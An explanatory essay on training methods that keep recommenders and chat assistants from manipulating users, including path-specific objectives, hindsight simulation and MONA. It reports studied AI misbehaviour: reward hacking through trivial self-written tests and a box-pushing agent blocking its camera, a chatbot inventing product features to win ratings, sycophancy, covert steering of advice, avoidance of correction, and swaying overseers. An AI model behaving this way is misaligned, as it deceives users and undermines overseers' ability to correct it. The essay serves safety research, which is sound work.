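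Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions of the method reduced drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves networks between separate groups of users, reduced drift at first, but it later made the networks more accurate, and drift increased.

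The reduction was only partial. Preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it keeps showing each user the same favourite topics. This drift doesn't come from an incentive, so removing incentives can't prevent it. These simulated users are not stable by the paper's own standard.

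### Why the two-topic feed does not change

The feed with topics A and B has the same problem. Suppose designers treat the user's interest in A as delicate and freeze it at its starting value of 52%. A then outscores B. If they instead use the interest the user would have under a default policy of random recommendations, it stays at about 52% and A still outscores B. If they use a rule that forecasts slow growth in the user's favourite topic, A's lead is larger. In all three versions, the feed shows A in every session and the user's interest in A drifts to 82%, as before.

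The objective has nothing to remove here because the feed shows A to get more clicks today, and the designers wanted to keep that route to reward.

So the method protects users against influence that sacrifices something now for a later gain, as with the pandas, but not when the item that suits them best today also changes them for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, with the example of a user who, because of their present worldview, would find radicalizing content more interesting than anything else available.

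The feed would fail under a different definition of incentive. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, a hypothetical system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective makes the user's preferences evolve differently than inaction would, whether or not the difference earns reward. If the user's interest in A would have stayed at 52% without the feed, the path-specific feed has an incentive to influence by this definition but not by that of Everitt and colleagues. Neither definition is mistaken, but a designer who reports that a system has "no incentive to influence users" should say which one applies.

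Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding influence outright. The system maximizes real-time reward but may use only policies under which preferences evolve exactly as they would under inaction. In the two-topic feed, where every item moves the user half a point, this rule would stop the drift only by requiring the feed to show nothing. Inaction was also the only policy that the rule counted as optimal in most of their examples.

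### Influence that is systematic without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman argued that the problem goes beyond innocent side effects. They criticized an early version of the recommender design, from *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), which scores posts by what users would have clicked on if their opinions had not changed.

Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. A cheap longsword and an expensive, flashy sword are equally good, and a new player knows this. If the game matches the player against a stronger opponent who carries the flashy sword, the player loses, blames the loss on the sword, and buys one. The designers therefore have the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. Under that ranking, the player buys the cheaper sword whoever the opponent is, so the system gains nothing from the manipulative match.

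Suppose the flashy sword were instead a flashy mace that is equally good but handles differently. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and also starts learning to use one. The system then has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use the mace but still rated the weapons equally. If every player who faces a mace changes in both ways, the data contains no such player.

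At least two models fit that data perfectly. In one, players buy a mace because they overrate it, so the imagined player buys the longsword and the correction works. In the other, players buy a mace because they know how to use it, so the imagined player buys the mace. Players' skills then act as a proxy for the ranking that the designers removed, and the system keeps setting up the same manipulative matches even though its diagram shows no incentive to change anyone's ranking.

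More varied data would help, but Armstrong and Gorman expect that players who learn mace skills without changing their ranking would be rare and unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then decide how to treat all its players based on data from these few.

The researchers who developed the incentive diagrams agreed in the comments that a variable can be unsafe even when a system has no control incentive over it, particularly if the variable is statistically related to the reward. They wrote that their concept captures whether controlling the variable could be a subgoal, and that they had added "instrumental" to its name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, since a system could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researchers accepted that there might be subtleties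 there. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues cited the objection as part of the problem of stability and left it to future work.

The reply successfully defends the definition, but the player still buys the same mace for the same bad reason. Checking the diagram for forbidden routes is therefore only a first step in protecting users. Designers would also have to measure whether the finished system shifts people's preferences in a consistent direction.

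### What designers have to supply

Even with plentiful data, experiments can't fully measure the effects that a path-specific objective requires. In the recommender simulation, a good recommendation today makes a user more loyal. Loyalty leads to more clicks later, which the designers permit. But a loyal user also sees more posts, and those posts change the user's preferences, which is the forbidden route. Measuring the permitted effect alone would require a user who became loyal because of today's recommendation but whose preferences then developed as if the recommendation had never happened, and no experiment can produce such a user.

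Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem to this effect that applies whenever there is more than one time step. Designers can avoid the problem by making extra assumptions, which a simulator can satisfy by construction, and in some cases they can bound the answer instead. Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, provided the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action. But a system that relies on a poor estimate may recommend things poorly and still influence users, as in the mace example.

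Someone also has to draw the diagram, and nobody knows the right way to divide a person into nodes. Mood, habit, belief and taste all affect one another, and logs record none of them directly. For their recommender, Everitt and colleagues needed to predict what the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click on. They suggested training the predictor as if each post were offered on its own. The commenter with the panda example objected that posts are not independent in practice, and that learning from only one post per user would discard most of the useful data.

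The designers decide what counts as delicate. The simulation did not treat loyalty as delicate, so its recommenders could earn reward by making people return more often. That is reasonable if people return because the articles are good. But if they return because they can't stop, it seems the designers should have protected loyalty, and the method would not have alerted them. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. It is a smaller one than deciding which preferences are good, since designers need only say which parts of a person the system should not be rewarded for changing.

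### Earlier versions of the idea

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalized an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. In one example, an AI makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. It can shut down at once, press the button itself and then shut down, make 10 paperclips and cause a human to press the button, or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. The designers want it to ignore its effect on the button. If nobody presses the button, the AI's score is the number of paperclips it made. If somebody does, it scores 10 for having shut down at once, 5 for having pressed the button itself, and 0 for either of the other two actions.

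Taylor fixed the state of the button at whatever the AI's own behaviour would cause, which makes the problem circular. If the AI shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes the paperclips, a human presses the button, and with the button pressed it would have done better to shut down. The only consistent solution is for the AI to choose between these two actions by tossing a fair coin. Versions with several steps gave stranger results, including solutions in which the AI sometimes keeps making paperclips after the human presses the button.

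A default that doesn't depend on the system's current policy removes the circularity. If the designers assume that nobody presses the button, the AI makes 10 paperclips, leaves the button intact and lets the human shut it down. Farquhar and colleagues require the default to be independent of the policy in this way because the usual guarantees that training will converge depend on it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses similar substitutions to stop systems from tampering with their reward functions. In one grid world, a system should collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the system visits a user who corrects the function. One solution has the system judge all future events by its current reward function. But if the system foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it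 avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that ignores this consequence neither seeks nor avoids correction. Similarly, a recommender that judges future outcomes by a user's current preferences could keep those preferences fixed so that its later recommendations still suit them. The path-specific objective rules this out by cutting every route from the action to the preferences, including routes through the system's later choices.

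Their other solution is a *counterfactual* reward function, the one the system would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the grid world, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The system works out that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. But the system may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, which is a serious fault if people's later decisions are supposed to count.

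Farquhar and colleagues show that both solutions are special cases of their framework, with a frozen state in the first and a default policy in the second. They add that all such designs are safe only if the delicate state is stable, a condition not acknowledged in the earlier work.

### Language models

The forbidden path through the user's preferences also exists when developers train a chat assistant on human ratings. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* applies causal influence diagrams to both cases and concludes that a system may have an incentive to manipulate the preferences of the people who give it feedback. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) puts these diagrams into the prompts of language-model agents to help them judge risky actions, but does not change the training objective. No published work up to late 2026 appears to have trained a language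 model on a path-specific objective that treats its users' preferences as delicate.

Scientist AI, a current proposal for a system that makes predictions and does not pursue goals, goes further and excludes influence through any part of the outside world from the objective. *AI Safety* (2026) describes its "consequence-invariant" training, which does not reward a prediction for the effects it has once people read it. The system could forecast that a message would change someone's mind, but causing the change would not raise its score. This avoids having to decide which parts of a person are delicate. The approach suits a system that only answers questions, but a recommender or tutor has to learn from how its actions affect people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also applies the requirement only to the training process, because a partly trained predictor can still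 make biased errors that push events in one direction.

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses the most similar method, but to protect the model from the user. It studied language models that change a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. In its test, a model with 7 billion parameters gave in to such pressure 77% of the time. Yang and Yeung wanted models to resist pressure but still change their answers when the user offered real evidence. So they ran the model a second time on a version of the prompt that kept the evidence but removed the pressure, and copied the internal signal that carries the answer from that run into the first.

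On 300 test cases with known correct answers, this approach scored perfectly on both resisting pressure and following evidence. A model trained only to resist pressure almost stopped responding to evidence. A version of the approach that needs no second run scored 0.73 for resisting pressure and 0.97 for following evidence.

The result shows that substituting a counterfactual value can block one kind of influence inside a language model and leave another intact. The substitution worked because the researchers could remove the pressure from the prompt and run the model again. Yang and Yeung expect worse results where the same words carry both pressure and evidence, as they often do in conversation. Protecting users would be harder still, because developers can't observe how the same person would have responded without the persuasion.

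A trained system may also pursue something other than its training objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a system's intention (why it chose its policy) from a control incentive (whether the best policy would gain from controlling something). Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a reason to keep the two separate in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because a system that says what its evaluators would believe can earn the same scores. Their theorem is about honesty, but the same caution applies to influence. Even if a diagram of the training objective shows no incentive to influence the user's preferences, the trained system may have learned a different aim that scored equally well.

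The stability assumption may be weaker for chat assistants than for feeds. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) had language models privately choose a side on questions with no right answer. In fresh conversations, users who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through. The researchers measured how much the advice varied with the user's view and with the model's own, and found that models covertly steered advice towards their own opinions. The pattern differed between models, and the researchers attribute it to training, "deliberately or not". The study did not measure the advice's effect on users. If people do follow such advice, a path-specific objective would not be enough to protect them, because a model can steer everyone the same way without being rewarded for it.

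## Training on long-term user outcomes

Training on a path-specific objective removes a system's incentive to change its users' preferences, but it doesn't necessarily penalize the system when users end up worse off. The second remedy adds that penalty to the training objective. A score assigned at the end of a session can't reflect harm that appears later, so this remedy requires measuring how users fare afterwards and feeding the results back into training.

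*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for chat assistants. In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone who sends mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time, and a rater who compares single replies may prefer it every time. After weeks of this, the user may still not have faced the possibility that the other person isn't interested. Raters don't penalize this delay, because it wasn't caused by any single reply.

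They want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated on long-term well-being, such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals and more accurate beliefs. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Providers would keep the usual training for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where people can judge an answer at once.

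Optimizing long-term outcomes can also help users when nobody's preferences change. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) describes a platform with eight users and two creators. Five users prefer the first creator, three prefer the second, and any creator who attracts fewer than four users leaves. If the recommender sends every user to their favourite creator, the second creator leaves, and three users are stuck with their second choice. If it instead sends the second creator one user who only slightly prefers the first, both creators stay. A penalty on preference shifts wouldn't teach a myopic recommender to do this, because no preferences shift.

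### What people approve of

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that people like sycophantic advice, meaning advice that agrees with or flatters them excessively, even though it may be bad for them. Across 11 language models, responses affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When readers of a forum post had judged that the poster behaved badly, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

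Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which forum readers had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model.

Flattery made people more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the live chats. It made them less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. Training on ratings would therefore encourage flattery, and training on return visits might too, even though return visits are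 a longer-term measure.

The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, according to a 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving model persuading people to make apologies they didn't owe. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the results don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered. They do show that ratings are a poor way to detect this kind of harm, which is the first step in the case for measuring later outcomes.

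Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that developers could fix the problem through product design without changing training. They reply that a model trained for short-term approval will keep undermining such fixes. In the live chats, however, the instructions alone were enough to stop the flattery. But they told the model to disapprove of everyone. A good adviser has to know when to disapprove, and instructions may not be enough to teach that.

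### Why one late result teaches so little

A developer could ask users a month later to rate how things turned out. Each user gives a single number but may have received hundreds of replies by then. Working out which replies made the outcome better or worse is called the credit-assignment problem.

Deciding how much credit each turn deserves is already a serious problem for AI agents that carry out tasks such as writing software. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and reports that these tasks often take between 10 and more than 100 turns. Simple methods give every turn the same credit, so if a mistake at turn 3 makes the task fail, dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty. A program eventually passes or fails its tests, but a user's assessment of the past month depends on work, sleep, friends and other apps as well as the AI.

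This noise makes the effect of a single session hard to detect. In the two-topic feed, suppose topic A is crash diets, and 60 sessions of it lower a user's later well-being score by 0.3 standard deviations, with each session contributing equally. One session then lowers the score by 0.005 standard deviations. To detect an effect that small at two standard errors, a company would need about 320,000 users in each of two randomly chosen groups. It would need about 90 in each to detect the effect of all 60 sessions together.

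Zhang proves that records of what a system did and how things turned out may not reveal even whether an action helped or harmed, no matter how many records there are. For example, a voice assistant might challenge users who sound calm and comfort users who sound upset, while its log stores only the words. If every user later reports a good outcome, the same log fits two possibilities. In the first, comfort would have failed the calm users, and a challenge would have served the upset users equally well, so challenging people is better on average. In the second, a challenge would have failed the upset users, and comfort would have served the calm users equally well, so comforting people is better on average.

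The direct solution is to return to the same moment and try the other action. Researchers can sometimes do this with a software task, but not with a person. A company could vary replies at random across users to measure average effects. However, some users would then get advice that the company expects to be worse.

### Three kinds of signal

Anderson and colleagues propose three ways to build a long-term training signal. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being. The scorer checks whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of resolving it too early, invites them to take another person's perspective, and offers support without endorsing everything they say. It can do this immediately, so there is no need to work out how much each reply contributed to a later outcome.

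But someone first has to show that the features lead to better outcomes. Cheng and colleagues offer a little support for one of them. In an exploratory analysis, they found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Even a valid feature can stop predicting better outcomes once developers train on it. An assistant could learn to end every reply with "Have you thought about how she feels?" and be rewarded whether or not the user thinks about it.

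A more resource-intensive option is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. If the predicted outcome improves after a reply, the reply gets credit immediately. *TRACE* (2026) describes RUDDER, an older, similar method that moves a delayed reward back to the decisions that made the outcome predictable. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing people's emotions in conversation, uses changes in a simulated user's state as rewards for each turn.

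A value model learns what tends to precede good outcomes, which may not cause them. For example, conscientious users may both make plans and do well later, so the model could assign a high value to whatever the assistant said just before they mentioned a plan, even if it had no effect. Zhang warns that such predictions are only proxies for an action's effect until someone tests them by intervening.

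The most resource-intensive option is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that end in greater clarity or less regret. Because this avoids dividing credit among individual replies, detecting the crash-diet effect took about 90 users per group instead of 320,000. The developer still has to wait for each outcome, and comparing two long conversations gives little guidance about which replies to change.

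Anderson and colleagues would use these signals alongside separate targets for truthfulness, support and the user's agency, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They concede that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, and they want them to be minimal and opt-in. They reply to critics that the current alternative, training on engagement and retention, also shapes people's lives in the long run, without anyone auditing it. This is a good reply to a company that already trains on engagement, but it doesn't answer critics who would rather not train on either engagement or long-term outcomes.

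### Adding rewards along the way

A value model's predictions can speed up learning, but extra rewards can also change what a system learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add them safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

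Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, but that other kinds of added reward can, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Suppose a user wants help with a quarrel and γ is 1. The potential is 0 when the user is stuck, 4 when they see the other person's side, 8 when they plan to apologize, and 0 in the end state. The assistant receives a reward of 10 if a follow-up shows that the quarrel is over.

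In a good conversation, the user goes from being stuck to seeing the other side (+4), then to planning an apology (+4), then to the end state (−8), and the follow-up adds 10. The total is 10, the same as without the extra rewards, but the assistant gets feedback starting with its first good reply.

Now suppose the designer gives 4 points for every step forward and subtracts nothing for steps back. The good conversation scores 18. An assistant scores 20 if it lets the user see the other side and lose sight of it again five times, even though the quarrel never ends. With potentials, each step back subtracts 4 points, so repeating this cycle adds nothing to the score. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper, describes a real case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

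The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. A value model is trained to estimate something close to this, so its predictions are natural candidates for Φ. The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly a system finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the speedup depends on the learner's initial estimates and the size of the ordinary rewards.

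Shaping can't correct a bad outcome measure. If the follow-up measures whether the user feels vindicated, flattery may earn the 10 points, and potentials will only help the assistant learn to flatter sooner. Anderson and colleagues also say that shaping helps with credit assignment, but someone still has to specify the long-term objective.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the follow-up and the final deduction. A company that finds the month's wait inconvenient might stop counting at the end of the session. The assistant would then keep its 8 points for a user who plans to apologize, even if the apology never comes. It would do best by producing whatever the value model scores highly.

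### Rating advice after seeing the result

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead of waiting for it. In ordinary training from human feedback, an evaluator judges a conversation as soon as it ends. If the conversation was about a purchase, the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that guess depends on what the chatbot just said. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by creating false hopes about the purchase.

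In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the user, real or simulated, first acts on the advice. A world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences, then generates the result, and the evaluator sees it before giving feedback. Write s for the state of the world, z for the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) for how well things can be expected to go from there. The two methods estimate different averages:

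- On the spot: the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the *user* believes likely.
- In hindsight: the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the *world model* predicts.

As long as the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot can't influence the world model's predictions the way it can influence the user's beliefs.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of advice: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three options. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is −1 for a purchase without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid,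 so the best buy scores 1.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and served as the world model. For each task, it supplied 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations, 10,000 of them for training. In the version called *partial hindsight*, the customer learned only about the product they had bought. The next table gives results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping task. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

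| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. Customers were very pleased but mostly bought the wrong product.

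Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
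|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most useful for the wider argument. On-the-spot ratings barely differed, and if anything were higher for the chatbot that misled people. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to replace that chatbot.

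This long-term outcome was easy to judge, however. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear-cut fact, and participants learned it within minutes. They were also shopping to meet a requirement that the researchers had assigned them, using replies that the chatbot had generated beforehand.

### What hindsight leaves in place

Hindsight greatly reduces the reward for misleading people about results, but it does less to reduce the reward for changing what they want. In the simulated tasks, the customer's requirement was part of the prompt, so no chatbot could talk the customer out of wanting 8K. A real adviser might do that, and the customer would then be satisfied with the purchase in hindsight, as the converted Bob would be with the conspiracy content. An evaluator who took no part in the conversation could help, because the assistant would have had no chance to change the evaluator's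 standards.

The chatbot can also hide whatever the simulation leaves out. In one reported failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $770 model and a $950 model both had them, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and learned that it had adjustable racks, but had no way of knowing that they could have saved $180. The purchase still scored 0.81 out of 1 on the paper's measure.

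A simulator can also be wrong, and training can then reward a chatbot for errors it didn't cause. If the simulator wrongly predicts that people who cut off a difficult friend are happier a year later, training will favour advice to cut off friends. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. This is correct, but it doesn't address errors the simulator makes on its own. Even so, the weaker simulator in the first table still produced a chatbot with positive utility.

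The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this. It concerns what happens when the simulation stops after N steps and ignores everything later. If rewards at each step can differ by at most 1, the resulting error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. A long enough simulation therefore makes the cut-off error negligible, but only if it predicts those 50 steps accurately. Predicting a friendship over 50 weeks is much harder than looking up the resolution of a television. The world model would also have to simulate the user's behavior, and *The Illusion of Intervention* found that simulated users can drift into being different people.

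### The two-topic feed with a long-term measure

The effect of long-term training on the two-topic feed depends on which outcome is measured later. If A is gardening and users are equally content at follow-up whatever their hobbies, the feed loses no reward by showing A in every session, and the user's interest in A still drifts to 82%. If the outcome is return visits, and people with a strong interest return more often, training rewards the drift.

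Now suppose A is crash diets, B is cooking, and the system loses the equivalent of 5 clicks if the user's interest in crash diets has risen above 70% at a follow-up after 60 sessions. Showing crash diets every time now earns about 35 clicks instead of 40. Showing cooking every time earns nearly 38, because the user's interest in cooking also grows with exposure. A system with a long enough horizon and enough data to learn this would show cooking from the first session, which neither the equal-weight penalty nor the path-specific objective achieved.

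But the system would also raise the user's interest in cooking from 48% to 78%, replacing one strong taste with another, because the follow-up penalized only the first. Showing the two topics equally often would keep the user's interests about where they started, but would get only about 30 clicks. The system would choose this only if the follow-up penalized the narrowing of someone's interests in itself, by the equivalent of more than 10 clicks.

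## Combining foresight with limits on influence

Training on long-term outcomes gives a system foresight, but also an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. Some researchers have looked for designs that keep the foresight and remove the incentive, such as the penalized long-horizon recommender. Other designs rely on an overseer for foresight, forbid the system from shifting preferences while it plans, or give every version of the user a veto.

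### Letting an overseer look ahead

The method in *MONA*, which comes from Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of counting expected later rewards, it favours the action a in state s that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a panel or another model, but the estimate must not use what happened after the action. An action therefore gets credit for later effects only if the overseer expected them.

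Short-sighted training of this kind can still produce far-sighted behaviour. If the overseer scores each action by the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the resulting system provably earns at least as much as the expert, whatever state it starts from.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, through steps that increase reward only in combination. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories is an example, because the first showing loses reward and only the later ones make up for it.

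In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. An automated grader rewarded the tests for being correct but ignored whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the tests were also rewarded when the code passed them, so writing easy tests increased the model's reward. After about 500 training steps, the model was exploiting this heavily. For one list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged.

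MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the tests for what happened at the coding step, and the model wrote code that actually sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests.

Here, the model's tests play the same role as a user's preferences in a recommender. They set the standard for the system's later work, and the system can make that work easier by changing them.

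A toy grid world allowed longer plans. The system earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. Systems with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. A one-step system with accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the one-step system became less reliable, but a somewhat longer horizon restored performance without leading the system to block the camera again.

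In another experiment with language models, MONA prevented a hack that ordinary training produced, but the hack returned when approval depended on how a frozen model finished the task.

### What an overseer would approve for a user

Nobody appears to have published a recommender or chat assistant trained with MONA on forecasts of how users will fare later. It is fairly clear, though, that such a system would have an overseer approve replies based on their expected effect on the user's life after the conversation.

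If a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed signals, an overseer who can see the earlier conversations might approve of "They're probably just busy" the first time and disapprove by the tenth. The assistant would get this feedback immediately, so nobody would have to work out months later which reply caused the harm. The overseer can also approve of replies that encourage welcome changes, such as a student's growing interest in maths, which a penalty on preference shifts might discourage.

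The overseer still has to decide whose standards to use. Suppose Bob arrives already converted, and the overseer looks two steps ahead, assuming that a converted Bob will keep getting conspiracy content and a natural Bob will be left alone. If the overseer scores those later steps as natural Bob would, doing nothing now totals −100 + 20 = −80 and showing the content totals 100 − 200 = −100, so the system does nothing and Bob recovers. If the overseer looks only one step ahead, doing nothing totals −90 and showing the content totals 0, so the system shows it and Bob stays converted.

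Suppose instead that the overseer forecasts how satisfied Bob will be at each moment. Converting natural Bob is then worth −100 + 200 = 100, while leaving him alone is worth 10 + 20 = 30. The overseer approves the conversion, and the system trained with MONA carries it out. MONA removes the system's incentive to find such plans on its own, but it can't correct an overseer who recommends them.

### When the overseer is wrong or persuadable

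Even a well-meaning overseer can forecast badly, and in the two-topic feed a modest error is enough to change what the feed shows. Suppose again that 60 sessions of crash diets will do the user harm equivalent to losing 5 clicks. An overseer who knows this could deduct a sixtieth of that, about 0.083 clicks, from every crash-diet item. Crash diets start only 0.04 clicks ahead of cooking, so the feed would show cooking from the start and keep showing it.

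An overseer who thought the total harm was 2 clicks would deduct about 0.033 per item. Crash diets would score highest in the first session, their lead would grow by 0.01 every session, and the user would drift to 82% as before. An overseer who judged each item in isolation might deduct nothing, since one half-point shift does no visible harm. The overseer therefore has to forecast the effect of recommending such items repeatedly.

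Follow-up work suggests that good approval is hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the original project's released results to confirm that, in the grid world, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never did. It then tested overseers that had to learn what to approve. In small pilot runs, the best calibrated overseer also produced no hacking, but the system did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The paper attributes this gap to the system learning too little. An assistant trained this way might never manipulate users but rarely help them much.

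The system can also try to sway the overseer. The causal-diagram test in *MONA* shows that the system has no incentive to control later states but does have one to control the approval for its current action. For example, it could word a reply to make a human rater expect good results from it. Letting the system explain its reply might improve the rater's forecast, but it would also give the system more opportunity to persuade the rater.

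The MONA paper acknowledges that its method doesn't prevent flattery, which needs only one reply. The paper recommends combining the method with other ways of helping people judge a system's output, and making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. For a chat assistant, that probably means a single reply, because treating a whole session as one step would leave room for manipulation within it.

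Users would make poor overseers of their own conversations. If they approve replies based on how helpful they expect them to be, their approval becomes the same kind of immediate rating that trained a shopping chatbot to invent product features. An overseer outside the conversation is safer, and MONA at least gives the system no reason to use one reply to make that overseer more lenient toward later ones.

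Developers might hope to improve the forecasts by using real outcomes. The researchers rank six ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. The researchers usually have the overseer predict how useful the action will be if the system carries on. A prediction market or a research team could make the forecast instead, but the overseer would then have to trust them. Simulations come next, and the last option is to observe what actually happens, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Hindsight simulation is near that end of the ranking, and the researchers consider foresight safer for very capable future systems.

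MONA misses good strategies that no overseer would foresee. If a month of dull exercises made students love maths, a tutor trained on long-term outcomes might discover this, but a MONA tutor would learn to assign the exercises only if an overseer already expected them to work. Partly because of this drawback, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could usually notice and correct. That reasoning is weaker for gradual changes in users, which people may not notice for months.

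### Planning without moving anyone's preferences

A long horizon is less worrying if the system may not use it to change people. This is the idea behind constrained real-time reward, the rule from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that forbids influence outright. Write θₜ for the user's mental state at step t. The system maximizes

E[Σₜ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

which is real-time reward, but it may use only a policy π for which

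P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where π_noop is the inaction policy. In words, every possible course of the user's mental states must be exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing.

The system can still plan ahead in other respects. On the platform with eight users, for example, it could act to keep both creators, because nothing the recommender does there changes users' preferences.

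The rule also has an advantage over penalties that compare people with their starting tastes, because it requires the system to allow changes that would have happened anyway. If a friend teaches someone to cook, the system must let the new interest grow. If Bob were already converted when he arrived, he would recover under the rule, because he would recover if the system did nothing.

The drawback is that the system can't help anyone by changing them. A therapy chatbot could not help a user leave an unhealthy pattern of thought any sooner than they would have without it. Even giving a user plain information might break the rule, because the paper's definition of mental states includes beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in what a person wants, but they note that current methods of learning rewards from people's feedback don't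 separate the two.

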